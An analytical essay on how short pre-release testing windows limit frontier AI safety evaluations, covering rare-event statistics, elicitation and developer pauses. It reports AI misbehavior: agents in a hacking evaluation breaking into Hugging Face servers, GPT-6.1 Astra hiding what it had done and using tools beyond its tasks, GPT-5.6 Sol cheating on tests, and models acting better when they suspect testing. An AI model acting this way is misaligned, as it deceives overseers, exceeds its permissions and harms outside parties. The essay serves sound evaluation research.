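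METR's work on Mythos 5.1 shows that readers can sometimes learn little about an assessment from how long the evaluator had access to the model. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It used its 10 business days of access to add a small number of its own tests. It concluded that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate AI research projects lasting several weeks, and called the assessment preliminary.

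Information of this kind can make up for a lack of testing time. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about the model. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says those answers made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading. But an evaluator who relies on the developer's answers is less independent than one who has time to check them.

More time alone would not let evaluators answer every question. In its June 2026 work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) considered how to interpret a future model that misbehaved much less often. The model might be safer, or it might have learned to hide its misbehavior from the developer's monitoring. METR thinks a traditional pre-release evaluation can't settle this, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

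### When less time may be enough

OpenAI's defense in 2025, that automated tests take less time, is reasonable within limits. A computer can run hundreds of test problems overnight, and a team can reuse the tests it built for one model on the next. CAISI's week with Opus 4.6 shows how much an evaluator can do this way.

The defense is weakest for the most capable models, because quick tests are less informative for them and more of the useful evidence has to come from slow ones. Opus 4.6 did so well on Anthropic's automated biology tests that the tests could no longer show it was below the next capability threshold, so the company had to rely mainly on uplift trials and on experts probing the model. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic skipped many of its older automated tests of AI research skills because recent models had already beaten the best human scores.

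A small update may also need less testing than a major new model. Anthropic (2026) used only automated tests to check Claude Haiku 5.5 for chemical and biological risks, because the model wasn't among its most capable. Because the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 hadn't reached Anthropic's higher thresholds, the company reasoned that Claude Sonnet 5.5 hadn't either. This leaves evaluators more time for the models most likely to be dangerous.

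The shortcut works only if the weaker model is weaker in every way that matters. Haiku 5.5 beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of a test about RNA sequences, although it struggled to use its predictions. This reasoning also doesn't explain why UK AISI had only 3 days with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic treated as more capable than Opus 4.5.

A short final window is less worrying if evaluators have already tested earlier checkpoints. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6 during training, some without safeguards. Different snapshots did best in different areas, so Anthropic based its assessment of dangerous capabilities on the highest score any of them achieved. This rule is cautious, and it means much of the evidence existed before the last checkpoint was ready.

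Early testing helps less with safeguards, which developers may still be changing just before a launch. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around the model's cyber safeguards, in only six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, but UK AISI couldn't properly test whether the final configuration worked. Factors other than a lack of time can also prevent such a check, but the case shows why evaluators may need a second testing period after the developer has responded to their findings.

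### Whether windows are getting shorter

The published figures don't show a general decline since 2024. METR's windows, the longest series, became longer and then somewhat shorter:

| Model | Date | METR's time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 1 week |
| o3 | April 2025 | 15 days or 3 weeks |
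| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 weeks |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 10 business days |

METR had about twice as long with Mythos 5.1 as with the models it tested in early 2025, but none of the testing periods in the table reached the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice suggests for most evaluations.

The time UK AISI has had with Anthropic's models suggests the opposite trend, but the series has only four entries. The first three cover tests for sabotage and similar behavior, while the last is a refusal of all access before release. Access didn't steadily disappear, since the institute also tested other Anthropic models in between. Besides Mythos 5, it ran cyber range tests on Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026.

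Comparing OpenAI's testing programs for GPT-4 and GPT-4o with METR's 7 days on GPT-4.5 makes the claim that months have turned into days look stronger than it is. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, and GPT-4o's red-teamers had about two and a half months. But these figures cover whole programs with many participants, and the GPT-4 figure counts from recruitment, so individual experts may have had much less time. Short windows also aren't entirely new. UK AISI and US AISI (CAISI's former name) described their joint testing of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024, as taking place during a "limited period".

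The sample is also far from random. miclchen notes that many models had outside testing, but nobody published how long it lasted. The published times may overstate the typical testing time, since a developer has more reason to advertise three weeks than three days. They may also understate it, because evaluators often mention a short testing time to explain why their results are limited.

Developers have some control over what evaluators publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that its testers sign non-disclosure agreements and that the company reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. OpenAI presents this as a way to publish more without revealing secrets, and the reports on GPT-5 show that evaluators can still disclose their dates. But the terms of the agreements are confidential, so outsiders can't easily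 learn what access an evaluator asked for and didn't get.

Models with no outside testing before release are largely missing from the record. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as having no company involvement. METR can test such models once they are public, but this gives it no time before release. The zero for Mythos 5.1 is in the table only because people told a newspaper about it. If the table included every model with no outside testing before release, the average window would be shorter.

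Two weeks of testing in 2026 may cover a smaller share of the necessary work than two weeks did in 2024. Axios reports that larger tests use more and more computing power, and Apollo's experience with Opus 4.6 suggests that evaluators increasingly need time to design tests that a model won't recognize. Nobody has published the figures that could confirm that the share has fallen, such as the number of days evaluators thought they needed for each model.

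The windows are an even weaker measure of a developer's internal effort, since a developer can give outside evaluators little time and still test a model thoroughly itself. Anthropic runs most of its evaluations in-house, so UK AISI's 3 days were a small part of the testing of Opus 4.6. OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that models like GPT-6 Astra must pass before staff can use them internally, and no outside evaluator's window would include that work.

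A developer can give outside evaluators a long testing period and still do a poor internal evaluation. In the hypothetical release, the developer could give METR three weeks with an early checkpoint and still move 2 of its own 4 evaluators to product integration. METR would finish its tests on time, and its report would not show that 28 person-days of the developer's own testing had not been done.

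## What a shortened evaluation can miss

The effect of the 28 missing person-days depends on which part of the evaluation they come from. Evaluators first set up and debug their tests. They then work on elicitation, run the tests, read the transcripts (records of what the model did) and interpret the results. More computing power can shorten some of these steps, but others still take people's time.

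### From access to conclusion

| Step | What more computing power can speed up | What still takes people's time |
|---|---|---|
| Set up | Very little | Arranging access, choosing tests, building test environments |
| Debug | Trial runs | Working out whether the model or the test is at fault |
| Elicit | Trying many prompts and tools at once | Inventing them and fixing repeated failures |
| Run | Most of the work, because runs can go side by side | Restarting runs that break |
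| Read transcripts | A first scan by another AI model | Checking what the scan flagged or missed |
| Interpret | Very little | Nearly everything |

Debugging matters because a faulty test can make a capable model look weak. Transluce, which makes software for analyzing transcripts, found that a set of hacking tasks called InterCode lacked software packages that GPT-4o tried to use. Adding them raised the model's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists similar faults, including a scoring bug that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's results by 16%. Other faults inflate a model's score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test agent whose built-in examples included actual test questions. The researchers noticed this only after they had finished evaluating the agent.

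Reading an evaluation's transcripts takes longer than running the evaluation. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* studied 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 hacking tasks, and many of the transcripts were as long as a novel. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need 133 eight-hour days. The transcripts showed that one model had refused the task in 10% of its attempts and another had set off its provider's misuse filter in 30%. A success rate alone counts all of these as failures, as if the model lacked the skill. AI models can scan transcripts quickly, but UK AISI advises having people check a sample of the results, with several checkers where the question is a matter of judgment.

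Interpretation can change a result more than any other step. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it estimated the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement, and it couldn't have determined which to use by running the same tests more times.

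UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) estimated that automated tests could run within a few days, but that quality checks and reporting extended the process to one or two weeks. Full expert testing and studies with human participants could take several weeks. AI models can now do some of this work, so these figures may be too high for 2026. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) still concludes that outside evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. This conclusion is based on published evaluations and discussions with experts, not on an experiment.

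Some of this work, such as setup and debugging, takes the same time no matter how many tests the team runs. Suppose it takes 8 of the 40 person-days in the invented release. If the team gets only 12 person-days, it has 4 left for the elicitation, testing and reading that were planned to take 32. A 70% cut in total time therefore reduces the time for those tasks by 87.5%.

### The statistics of rare behavior

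Some dangerous behavior appears only occasionally. Suppose the evaluators planned 300 runs to see whether the model ever sabotages a user's work. If they cut the runs in proportion to their person-days, they do 90, though the fixed set-up time might make the real cut deeper. They see no sabotage in those 90 runs.

If the model sabotages a run with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no sabotage in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

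(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 clean runs the bound is 1%, and with 90 it is 3.3%. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) works backward from the bound to the number of clean trials required, which is exactly 299 for a bound of 1%. The paper also warns against treating an observed rate of zero as proof that the true rate is zero.

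The chance of missing a behavior completely depends on how often it occurs:

| True rate per run | Chance that 90 runs miss it | Chance that 300 runs miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | Almost none |
| 1% | 40% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 74% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 97% |

The lost runs matter most for behavior that occurs in about 1% of runs. Either team would almost certainly catch behavior that occurs in 5% of runs, and either would probably miss behavior that occurs once in 10,000. Behavior that rare still matters after release because, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes, large-scale use can turn unlikely events into eventual certainties. If people gave the model a million similar tasks a day, it would sabotage about 100 of them. The evaluators would need about 30,000 clean runs to lower their bound to one in 10,000, so even the full plan was far too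 small.

These figures assume that each run is an independent draw from the situations the model will meet in use, but real test runs can overlap. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the institute built its sabotage scenarios by combining four elements, including the research goal and whether the model was working alone. Many scenarios therefore had elements in common. Another AI model played the user and could rewind a conversation to try a different approach, so several branches could share the same beginning.

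Statisticians often allow for this kind of overlap with an effective number of runs:

effective runs = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of runs per scenario, and *ρ* measures how alike the runs of one scenario are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose the 300 runs are 30 scenarios with 10 runs each. If *ρ* is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 55 independent runs, and the bound rises from 1% to a little over 5%. If *ρ* is 1, they are equivalent to 30, and the bound is about 10%. Evaluators can't estimate *ρ* from a clean result, because all 300 outcomes are zero and so don't differ between scenarios. A team that is short of time and repeats a few finished scenarios many times can therefore report a large number of runs that provide little evidence.

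The bound also depends on someone noticing sabotage when it happens. Souly and colleagues used an AI grader, which flagged a few runs. People reviewed some of these and found only false alarms. Because the institute had no confirmed case of sabotage, it had trouble tuning the grader. If a grader catches only 80% of real cases, the bound from 300 clean runs is 1.25%.

### Weak elicitation

Capability tests can produce a similar false negative, in which evaluators miss a dangerous ability the model has. A model may fail a task it could have solved with better elicitation, such as better tools, clearer prompts or more attempts. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and cites research in which it improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would.

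In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how scores rise when evaluators let models work longer. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The models could submit many answers to each problem, and they summarized their earlier work so they could keep going. Each model tried each problem ten times, and in half of the attempts it was told whether its answers were correct.

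| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

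The gain on FrontierMath is imprecise, because the experiment used only 12 of its problems and the models differed widely. The scoring was also generous, since a model got credit for any correct answer, even if it later submitted a wrong one. Telling the model when it was right also increased the gain, which on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. A hacker usually gets similar feedback by seeing whether an attack has worked, but someone asking for help with a biological weapon may have no quick way to check the answer.

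Budgets can still matter in software despite the small gains there, since the usual budgets were already large. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two computer benchmarks by about 25%. Cutting a generous budget can lower measured performance much more than extending it would raise it.

The effect is especially clear in hacking. All ten models that UK AISI tested on its hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete tasks that take a human about 2 hours with 80% reliability. With 50 million, they could do the same for tasks that take about 14 hours. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million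 tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. A difference that large could determine whether the model crosses a capability threshold.

More tokens don't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint testing exercise in which a much larger token budget hardly improved one unnamed model's success rate on the Cybench hacking problems. The model may have wasted the extra tokens. UK AISI finds that newer models make better use of large budgets, so a limit that was high enough for last year's model may be too low for this year's.

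These experiments varied computing power rather than the evaluators' working days, so they are strong evidence about evaluations that are short of compute. A team short of days could start all its long runs at once, and UK AISI's 50-million-token runs cost only about $10 each on average. But the team would need permission to use the model that heavily, and outside evaluators often have to share a connection with capped usage. The team would also have less time for the part of elicitation that depends on people. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that human help can reveal the most a model can do, for example by getting it past a broken tool or a CAPTCHA.

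### Testing one checkpoint and releasing another

Even a thorough evaluation applies only to the version tested. A later version may be more capable, as the newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview was, or may behave in ways the earlier one did not. A longer evaluation window can make this problem worse. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change significantly during 20 business days of pre-release testing.

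Developers can repeat a few tests on the final checkpoint, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6. This works fairly well for skills, because developers can run an automated benchmark overnight and see a large jump in its score, but it works poorly for rare behavior. If the last round of training introduces sabotage at a rate of 1%, a check of 30 runs on the final version will miss it 74% of the time. Even 300 clean runs on an earlier version can't make up for that unless the evaluators have another reason to think the two versions behave alike.

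### Models that recognize tests

The statistics also fail if the model behaves better in tests than in use. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research reports that when researchers removed the parts of OpenAI o3's reasoning in which it considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning in other runs, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A set of 300 runs without a failure may therefore show only how the model acts when it suspects it is being tested.

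Evaluators can check the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but a model may recognize a test without writing that down. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview and found signs that it recognized a test without saying so in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% in which it said so. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the access needed for such checks. Apollo is itself an evaluator and would benefit from that access, but the experiments support its argument.

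More realistic tests take a lot of human work. Souly and colleagues studied the tools and network requests of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to build a convincing imitation of it. On ordinary programming tasks, the most accurate model could tell the imitation from real sessions only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models did better on the sabotage scenarios, often because they noticed that the situation was unusually sensitive. A more realistic imitation can't fully solve this problem, since evaluators want to know how a model acts in sensitive situations.

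A short window leaves little time to create new test scenarios, so evaluators may have to reuse ones the model already recognizes. They can still learn something by reading the model's reasoning. METR used an AI model to review GPT-5's reasoning, and this review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 probably wasn't underperforming on purpose.

### Two meanings of "no evidence found"

Evaluators need only one clear demonstration to show that a model can do something dangerous, even if most of their tests are unfinished. They need a search that would have found the ability if it were there to show that the model probably can't. But at a release gate, a team that ran out of time can write "no evidence found", just as a team that searched thoroughly can.

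Finding no sabotage in 90 runs is much weaker evidence than finding none in 300. Suppose the people deciding whether to release a model think it equally likely that the model never sabotages work and that it does so in 1% of runs. After 300 independent runs without sabotage, they should put the chance that it sabotages work at about 5%, but after only 90 they should put it at 29%. If the evaluators ran no sabotage tests, the chance stays at 50%, and "no evidence found" is still literally true.

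Readers can tell these cases apart only if the report describes the search. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks. Developers would report the exact version tested, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the results that would rule a capability in or out. They would also report how much time people had to interpret the results before deployment. Because the standard covers only reporting, a developer could meet it with a poor evaluation, but readers would be more likely to notice.

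Souly and colleagues word their findings carefully. They report finding "no instances of research sabotage" in four models, but explain that a model might commit sabotage only when it is confident it won't be caught. They also list the kinds of sabotage they didn't test. A status report that only marks the evaluation as complete would leave all of this out.

### When more time adds little

Extra days of testing are less valuable when a model is clearly below a threshold. In November 2025, METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to almost 6 hours. Despite that wide range, METR could conclude that the model was a low-risk improvement on earlier ones. Its later work on GPT-5.6 Sol was messier, and METR relied on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was below OpenAI's Critical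 threshold for self-improvement.

Evaluators can also stop adding compute once it no longer helps. On HealthBench, all six models in McFadyen and colleagues' experiment leveled off within the usual budget. UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model solve harder tasks. But a model can also level off because its tools are poor, so evaluators need some time to rule that out before they stop.

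A model can also be so clearly above a threshold that more testing won't change the answer. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed nearly all of the longest tasks in its set of short hacking problems, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Evaluators would learn little about the limits of the models' abilities by rerunning the same tasks, and writing harder ones takes people's time. For the gate decision, the developer already knows enough to require stronger safeguards, and its evaluators can spend their remaining days trying to break those safeguards.

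## Releases and training runs stopped or delayed for safety

OpenAI and Anthropic have several times held back a model or stopped training one, citing safety. These cases seem to contradict the comparison with the invented release, where the date stays at day 35 whatever happens to the evaluation. How much they weaken the comparison depends on why the developer held back the model or stopped training it.

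By day 32 of the invented release, the 2 remaining evaluators still have 28 person-days of work to do. Suppose they have found nothing alarming so far. A developer that always cancels a release after a bad test result could still release this model, and so could one that stops work after every serious incident. Only a delay for unfinished tests shows directly that an incomplete evaluation can postpone a release.

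| What the developer held back | When | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Release of OpenAI's open-weight model | July 2025 | Unfinished tests |
| General access to Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | Worrying result (hacking ability) |
| Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning | Summer 2026 | Incident, along with early results for Astra |
| Some of Anthropic's training | Summer 2026 | Incidents |
| Parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release | August 2026 | Worrying result, then unfinished safeguards |
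| Training of OpenAI's most capable models | September–October 2026 | Incident |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Bad result |

### Bad test results

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra, but cancelled the launch in late September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that cited an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests, however, it didn't follow its instructions closely enough. It used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its tasks, without asking permission. It also showed "higher levels of deception" by hiding what it had or hadn't done.

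Gangwar doesn't say who made the decision, which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework assigns to the chief executive or a delegate. The account also gives no test scores, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the cancellation but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how OpenAI had decided. Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying fault. If so, evaluators will need new tests for the next version and time to build them.

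The cancellation is good evidence that a problem found in safety tests can stop a planned release at OpenAI. It was probably an easier decision than the one in the invented release, though, because OpenAI hadn't announced a date for GPT-6.1 Astra and had released three other new models that month.

A cancellation is much weaker evidence that a developer tests thoroughly. Suppose a full evaluation would catch a fault like this one 95% of the time and a rushed evaluation would catch it 60% of the time, and that any developer who finds it cancels the release. Someone who starts out thinking it equally likely that a developer runs full or rushed evaluations then sees it cancel a faulty model. The chance that its evaluations are full rises only from 50% to 61%:

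0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 0.61

These percentages are invented, but the point holds whenever a rushed evaluation would often have found the same fault.

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of cancelling the release. According to MacRumors (2026), only selected companies, including Apple, can use the model, because the model can exploit the software flaws it finds. A developer that restricts access in this way can still reach its release milestone on the planned day, with fewer customers.

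Releasing a model only to selected companies can also give evaluators more time, because the developer can finish testing its safeguards against misuse by the public before offering the model more widely. UK AISI later found that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview was more capable, which shows why that time could be useful. But the selected companies are already using the model, so any fault that affects ordinary work can harm them while the tests continue.

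### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during a safety evaluation. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype, which OpenAI (2026) said was more capable and was never intended for release.

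The test, called ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for answers on other organizations' systems. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and disclosed its role two days later.

Staff had several earlier chances to stop the evaluations, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident:

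- In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission.
- On June 27, responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym evaluation, and on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop.
- On July 5, after another alert, OpenAI took an affected internal service offline and began fixing it.
- On July 7, the cyber evaluations resumed. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

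OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained in The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that monitoring had not covered the model involved because the company had underestimated it.

OpenAI attributes the restart, which came two days after a serious security problem, to a lack of understanding rather than to pressure to meet a date. The leaders handling the July 5 alert didn't understand the significance of what the agents had been doing, although another team had seen signs of it in May. Warnings about HealthCare.gov also failed to reach everyone who needed them.

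OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in to the models' misaligned behavior, gaps in the safeguards for internal evaluations, previously unknown software flaws and a weak response to early warnings. It doesn't blame a shortage of time or staff. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, also investigated and spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They focused on the models' behavior between July 7 and July 13. Their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes, so their work was unlikely to settle whether OpenAI's safety staff had been overstretched.

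OpenAI was still reviewing its response process when it published these findings, and the review could find other causes. For now, the break-in is poor evidence that companies take people and time away from safety work to meet release dates. The model mainly responsible had no release date, and the harm came from a test OpenAI ran rather than one it skipped. More days of the same testing would have given the agents more opportunities to break out.

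### OpenAI's pauses in training

After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. Work on customer products continued.

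Besides the break-in, OpenAI cited the early evidence about Astra as a reason for the pause. It told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The company hasn't explained how long it would have paused for either reason alone.

The new safeguards included stronger isolation of test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. On June 27, staff had let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after any highest-priority alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

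OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers, which is the computing power models use to produce outputs. The Next Web described this as "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it. For every 100 units of monitored inference, OpenAI needs about 20 more for the monitors, so monitoring takes one sixth of the combined 120. If the budget were fixed, the company would have to cut monitored inference by about 17% to make room. Monitoring's share of OpenAI's total computing power would be smaller still, because that total includes computing the monitors don't cover. The figure is unrelated to OpenAI's 2023 promise to give 20% of its computing power to safety research.

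Even so, this is an unusually concrete commitment of resources. OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. A manager who is short of chips would break that rule by dropping the monitoring, but could take chips from an evaluation team without breaking any published rule.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, ten days after announcing that it was on hold. In its September update on Astra, OpenAI said the new safety and security requirements were in place for the run, although it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

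OpenAI soon stopped again, pausing training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet in September, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On October 23, OpenAI announced that training had resumed. By then it had tightened security and barred internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that the company used its strongest models to search for weaknesses in the new setup.

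The second pause suggests that OpenAI was willing to stop more than once. The company had met its own conditions for resuming the large run in August, but within weeks another model reached the internet. A milestone such as "requirements in place" can therefore be as uncertain as "evaluations complete".

### Moving staff toward safety work

When a developer pauses a training run until safeguards are stronger, the work on safeguards becomes critical in the scheduling sense, because each day it slips delays the run by a day. In the invented release, the manager takes people from the evaluation because product integration is holding up the launch, and would move people to the safeguards if those were holding up the next model.

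OpenAI seems to have done this during the pause, when it redirected staff to security, safety and alignment and gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to the more secure computing environments. This is some of the best public evidence of staff moving toward safety work at an AI developer, but it doesn't refute the mechanism in the invented release. Managers can be prioritizing the critical path in both cases, which helps safety work only while that work is holding up something important.

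Anthropic's experience fits this explanation less neatly. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April, months before it reported the incidents that led to its own training pause. Whatever the reason, the company shifted people from product work to security, the reverse of what happens in the invented release.

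Neither company has said how many of these people tested models for dangerous capabilities. Security engineers mostly protect computers and networks, so a developer could hire or transfer many of them and still leave its evaluators short of time.

Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that it reported in late July, one of which was Mythos 5's unauthorized actions in UK AISI's hacking tests. Anthropic later introduced a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Like OpenAI's pauses, this one responded to something that had already gone wrong. The public accounts don't suggest that Anthropic stopped because planned tests were unfinished.

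### Delays for unfinished work

The clearest case of a release delayed by unfinished tests came a year earlier. On July 12, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the following week's planned launch of the company's open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download and run. It was the model's second delay. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reproduces his announcement, in which he wrote that the company needed "time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas". He didn't know how long this would take.

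Altman's announcement is the strongest counterexample among the cases here. Taken at face value, it means that OpenAI moved a public launch date because its tests weren't finished, which the manager in the invented release refuses to do. Altman didn't mention a bad result or an incident.

Suppose a developer that protects its evaluations delays 90% of the releases whose tests are unfinished, and one that neglects them delays only 10%. Someone who starts at even odds and sees the developer delay one release with unfinished tests should be 90% confident that it protects its evaluations. The same person should be only 61% confident after a cancellation like the one in the earlier example.

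However, early tests may have turned up something worrying that Altman didn't mention, or the model may have needed other work as well. The postponement also came only days before the planned launch, so OpenAI had either allowed too little time for testing or decided late that it needed more.

Open weights also make it more valuable to wait for safety tests. Altman wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. If OpenAI finds a fault in a model that runs on its own servers, it can add safeguards or withdraw the model, but it can't do that with copies people have already downloaded. A developer that delays an open-weight model for testing might therefore be less willing to delay its other models.

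After the precautionary designation in August, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra while it strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI also added safety testing during the delay.

The safeguards OpenAI tested before launch look better than the earlier ones on its own measures. In tests that tried to bypass restrictions on hacking help, GPT-6.1 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test, inspired by the Hugging Face incident, gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. These results covered only that version of Astra, and OpenAI cancelled the model less than a month after publishing them.

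The delay shows that OpenAI will wait for some unfinished safety work after an early test reveals a risk. In the invented release, nobody may have run the test that would reveal the risk. If OpenAI's evaluators had been too rushed in early August to notice Astra's hacking ability, the company would not have had this reason to delay the release.

### Which decisions become public

A developer can publicize a pause as proof of responsibility, but it would have little to gain by disclosing that it had released a model with 28 person-days of tests missing. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and describes them as competing to show which is more attuned to safety concerns without losing customers to a stronger model.

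This weakens even the evidence from the open-weight model. Suppose that a developer has 10 releases with unfinished tests and announces every delay but no shortcut. If it neglects its evaluations and delays each release with a probability of 10%, the chance that outsiders see at least one delay is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Suppose two developers each have 10 models scheduled for release before their safety tests are finished. One protects its evaluations and delays 90% of such releases, while the other neglects them and delays 10%. If both announce their delays, the first is almost certain to announce at least one, and the second has about a 65% chance of doing so. Someone who starts at even odds and learns only that a developer has announced a delay should therefore be about 61% confident that it protects its evaluations, compared with 90% if they learned that one randomly chosen release had been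 delayed. The neglectful developer would ship about 9 of its 10 models without finishing the tests, and none of those 9 decisions would appear in the public record.

Publicity probably doesn't fully explain the pauses. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research, and some pauses followed incidents that were already public. An expensive pause shows that a company took the problem seriously, but because the pause can also help its reputation, it doesn't show how the company acts when its decisions aren't public.

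Some stops also go unreported, which would make developers look less careful than they are. A company has to explain a delay if it has announced a launch date, as OpenAI did with its open-weight model, but otherwise it can give evaluators another two weeks without anyone outside noticing. Anthropic's training pause could easily have remained private too. In mid-August, Anthropic was still insisting that its safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, it disclosed a pause of several weeks, which may already have begun when it was making that claim.

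## Scheduling and reporting rules that protect safety work

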